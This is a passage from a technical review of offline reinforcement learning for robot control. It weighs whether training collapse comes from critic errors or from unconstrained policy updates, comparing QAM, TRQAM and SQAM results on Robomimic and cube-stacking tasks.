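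The temperature was also milder than it may appear. Rewards were 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and V could only predict values between −0.1 and 1.1. If the critic's scores stay in that range, the tilt at β = 0.5 can change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most 1.8. Its divergence is then at most 0.045 per decision by the earlier Hoeffding bound, less than a tenth of the usual TRQAM budget. Tasks lasting several minutes involve hundreds of decisions, so small changes to each can add up to a large improvement.

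The policy hardly moves from the recorded actions, so it uses the critic's slope where the data are most informative. This may also explain why an IQL-style critic worked on the fleet and not with the cubes. The fleet's data were also richer, with 652 hours of recordings, about a third of them failures. The study is evidence that a fixed temperature can work with a bounded critic, but the policy was also tightly restrained.

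### Whether the critic or the policy update is the bottleneck

The two opposing positions come largely from the same researchers. In May 2026, Dong and colleagues argued that the main danger was a policy update that amplifies small critic errors. Five months later, Dong, Yoon and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck "may therefore lie less in the policy update than in the critic".

The best evidence for restraining the policy comes from Robomimic, where QAM and TRQAM trained their critics in the same way, apparently with the same ensemble pessimism, and only TRQAM remained stable. Preventing the collapse did not require correcting the critic. SQAM's need for very different values of λ across tasks also supports restraint, as does Flow Actor-Critic's sensitivity under weak imitation. In addition, a designer can measure and limit how far the policy has moved, but cannot check a critic's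 accuracy on actions missing from the data.

The strongest evidence for correcting the critic is TRQAM's gains of 18 and 23 points from the value penalty. The policy was already stable, and more freedom did not help it, but better scores from the critic did. Wang and colleagues' comparison supports this, since a new critic improved the robots with no change to the policy update. Dong, Yoon and colleagues add that a crude approximation of the backward equation was good enough once the critic improved. That argument is weaker, because the approximation lost 23 points in the two-cube test, which had no value penalty, so the policy update evidently still matters.

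Much of the disagreement comes from treating collapse and poor performance as the same problem. On Robomimic, the policy started well, and the task was to keep further training from destroying what it had learned. A KL budget addresses that directly. With four cubes, the policy started badly and could improve only if the critic's scores favoured better actions. A KL budget can't supply the information about which actions are better.

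It is still unclear whether a corrected critic could also prevent the collapse, because Dong, Yoon and colleagues did not test SQAM on Robomimic. Training QAM there with the value penalty, at the fixed values of β that failed before, would answer the question. If the loss stayed bounded, correcting the critic would be enough to stop the feedback; otherwise, the policy would need its own limit however the critic was trained.
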